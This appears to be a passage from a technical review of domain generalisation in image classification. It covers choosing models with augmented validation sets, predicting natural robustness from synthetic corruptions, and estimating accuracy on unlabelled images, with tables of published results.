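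The main experiment used the validation set to choose a learning rate and a training method. The candidate methods trained the model on photographs, on drawings of their edges, or on both, with or without the 76 alterations. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains in per cent. Mini-DomainNet is a smaller version of DomainNet, and NICO++ contains photographs of objects in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light.

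| Dataset and network | Chosen on unaltered images | Chosen on altered images | Chosen on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 51.75 | 65.85 | 66.19 |
| PACS, small vision transformer | 68.70 | 74.48 | 75.68 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.82 | 48.85 | 49.10 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 52.98 | 57.35 | 57.89 |
| Digits, small network | 72.51 | 82.61 | 83.83 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 78.73 | 93.56 | 94.47 |
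| NICO++, ResNet-18 | 26.86 | 29.12 | 29.12 |

Models chosen on altered images scored 8.6 points higher on average than models chosen on unaltered ones, and came within 0.6 points of models chosen on the test set. On PACS, a validation set with only one altered copy per image also worked much better than the unaltered images, so the advantage was not due to the larger number of validation images.

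These gains probably overstate what a user would get from tuning a single method. The candidates differed widely (from 43.5% to 61.0% on PACS with AlexNet, for example), so even a rough selection score could rule out the worst. On Camelyon17, selecting with the unaltered images led to plain training, which scored 78.7% here, although the same paper lists 86.4% for plain training in its comparison with other methods.

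Efthymiadis and colleagues also kept the method fixed and tuned one setting at a time. Choosing the learning rate on altered images instead of unaltered ones gained 1.0 point on average. Choosing the weight of the edge-drawing loss, which is more like choosing FRR-FT's penalty weights, gained 2.3 points on average, but this gain was 8.5 points on PACS with ResNet-18, 0.6 on NICO++ and zero on Camelyon17. The 76 alterations include artistic effects and edge detection, which look more like the cartoons and sketches in PACS than like slides from a new hospital. So resemblance to the test images may matter for validation as well as for training.

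Overlap would be a particular problem for FRR-FT. Its consistency penalty already trains the model on RandAugment copies, so a validation set of such images would tend to favour a large weight on that penalty (λ₂), whether or not it helped with real shifts. A user could avoid this by reserving some kinds of alteration for validation and keeping similar ones, such as rotation and shearing, on the same side of the split. These experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet or trained from scratch, so how well the procedure works with CLIP is still unknown.

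*PEER pressure* includes a separate test of this kind of validation set on PACS. Choosing a model on altered images raised accuracy on unseen styles from 43.5% to 49.0% for plain training, from 48.8% to 54.9% for RandAugment and from 57.5% to 59.3% for the paper's own method. But the validation score was a very poor estimate of accuracy. Across several values of two settings, it ranged from 74.7% to 79.9%, while real accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 57.8%. The worst setting still got the lowest score, and the setting with the highest score had real accuracy within 0.2 points of the best. The blurred copies in the made-up example behave the same way. Even so, *PEER pressure* tunes its main results on the test data, citing earlier work as precedent.

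### Which alterations predict natural robustness

Taori and colleagues found that average robustness to corruptions predicts natural robustness only weakly, but a better selection of corruptions might predict it better. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici looked for rules for selecting them. They started with 40 corruptions and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training on one protects a model against the other.

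Suppose a plain model keeps 50% of its usual accuracy on blurred images, a model trained on blurred images keeps 90%, and a model trained on noisy images keeps 70%. Training on noise then gives half the improvement on blurred images that training on blur does. The overlap score is the average of this fraction and the equivalent fraction for blur training tested on noisy images, or zero if the average is negative.

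A clustering program used these scores to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five of them correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortion, and the sixth is mixed. Laugros and colleagues then tested 21 ImageNet models. Across these models, the correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another averaged 0.67 if both corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were not.

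They then generated 1,000 random selections of each type and compared how much accuracy the models lost on each selection with how much they lost on natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

| Corruptions | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
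| 6, from six categories | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 18, from six categories | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Covering more categories and adding more corruptions both helped, as did balancing the corruptions across categories. With 12 corruptions from six categories, the mean correlation fell from 0.74 for an even split to 0.68 for the most uneven one. The improvement over ImageNet-C is largest on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but ImageNet-C is the better predictor on ImageNet-V2, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

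These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, partly because Laugros and colleagues use the raw drop in accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues first remove the part that ID accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues describe their models' ID accuracies as comparable, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general accuracy may still account for some of the correlation.

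By these criteria, RandAugment's operations alone would make a narrow validation set, because they cover spatial changes, lighting and colour but include no noise and only mild blur.

### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled images

A hospital may need to know whether a model is 90% or 60% accurate on its slides, not only which of several models is best. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimate this from unlabelled images of the new domain. Their method treats whole datasets as training examples:

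1. A program makes many altered versions of a labelled dataset. For each version, it pastes the objects onto backgrounds cut from another photograph and applies three of six operations, all of which also appear in RandAugment.
2. It measures the classifier's accuracy on each version, which is possible because the labels carry over.
3. It summarises each version by the mean and covariance of the classifier's features, and by their distance from those of the original training set.
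4. It trains a second model to predict accuracy from this summary, then applies that model to the unlabelled images.

The distance is the Fréchet distance, ‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½), where μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance for the training set, μ and Σ are those for the altered version, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Across the altered versions, the distance had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy. The table compares a linear prediction from the distance alone with a neural network that uses the whole summary. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

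| Real test set | True accuracy | Linear estimate | Neural network estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The neural network's estimates were within about four points on all five sets. The linear estimate was nearly 14 points too low on Caltech, whose plain backgrounds make its images unlike the training photographs but easy to classify. Distance from the training data is therefore an imperfect measure of difficulty. Counting the images that the classifier labelled with over 70% confidence was even more accurate on the three photographic sets, but failed badly on digits.

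Deng and Zheng warn that their method assumes the alterations can approximate the real variation. Later results suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 11.8 points for Deng and Zheng's method on five image classifiers, compared with 3.8 points for its own method, MetaEvaluator. MetaEvaluator uses an image generator to vary lighting, materials, camera, background and context, and learns from a pool of reference models how such changes affect accuracy. For a new classifier, it adjusts only a small set of numbers describing it, which takes a minute or two.

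Ranking models requires less information than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a different hospital, and its rankings had correlations of up to 0.943 with the true order. For six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that two neighbours in the ranking are swapped. The method needs no labels from the new hospital, but like the methods of Deng and Zheng and of Pham and colleagues, it needs images from the place where the model will be used. These methods can help a hospital check a model before relying on it, but they cannot be used to set the penalty weights for a camera trap that has not yet taken any photographs.
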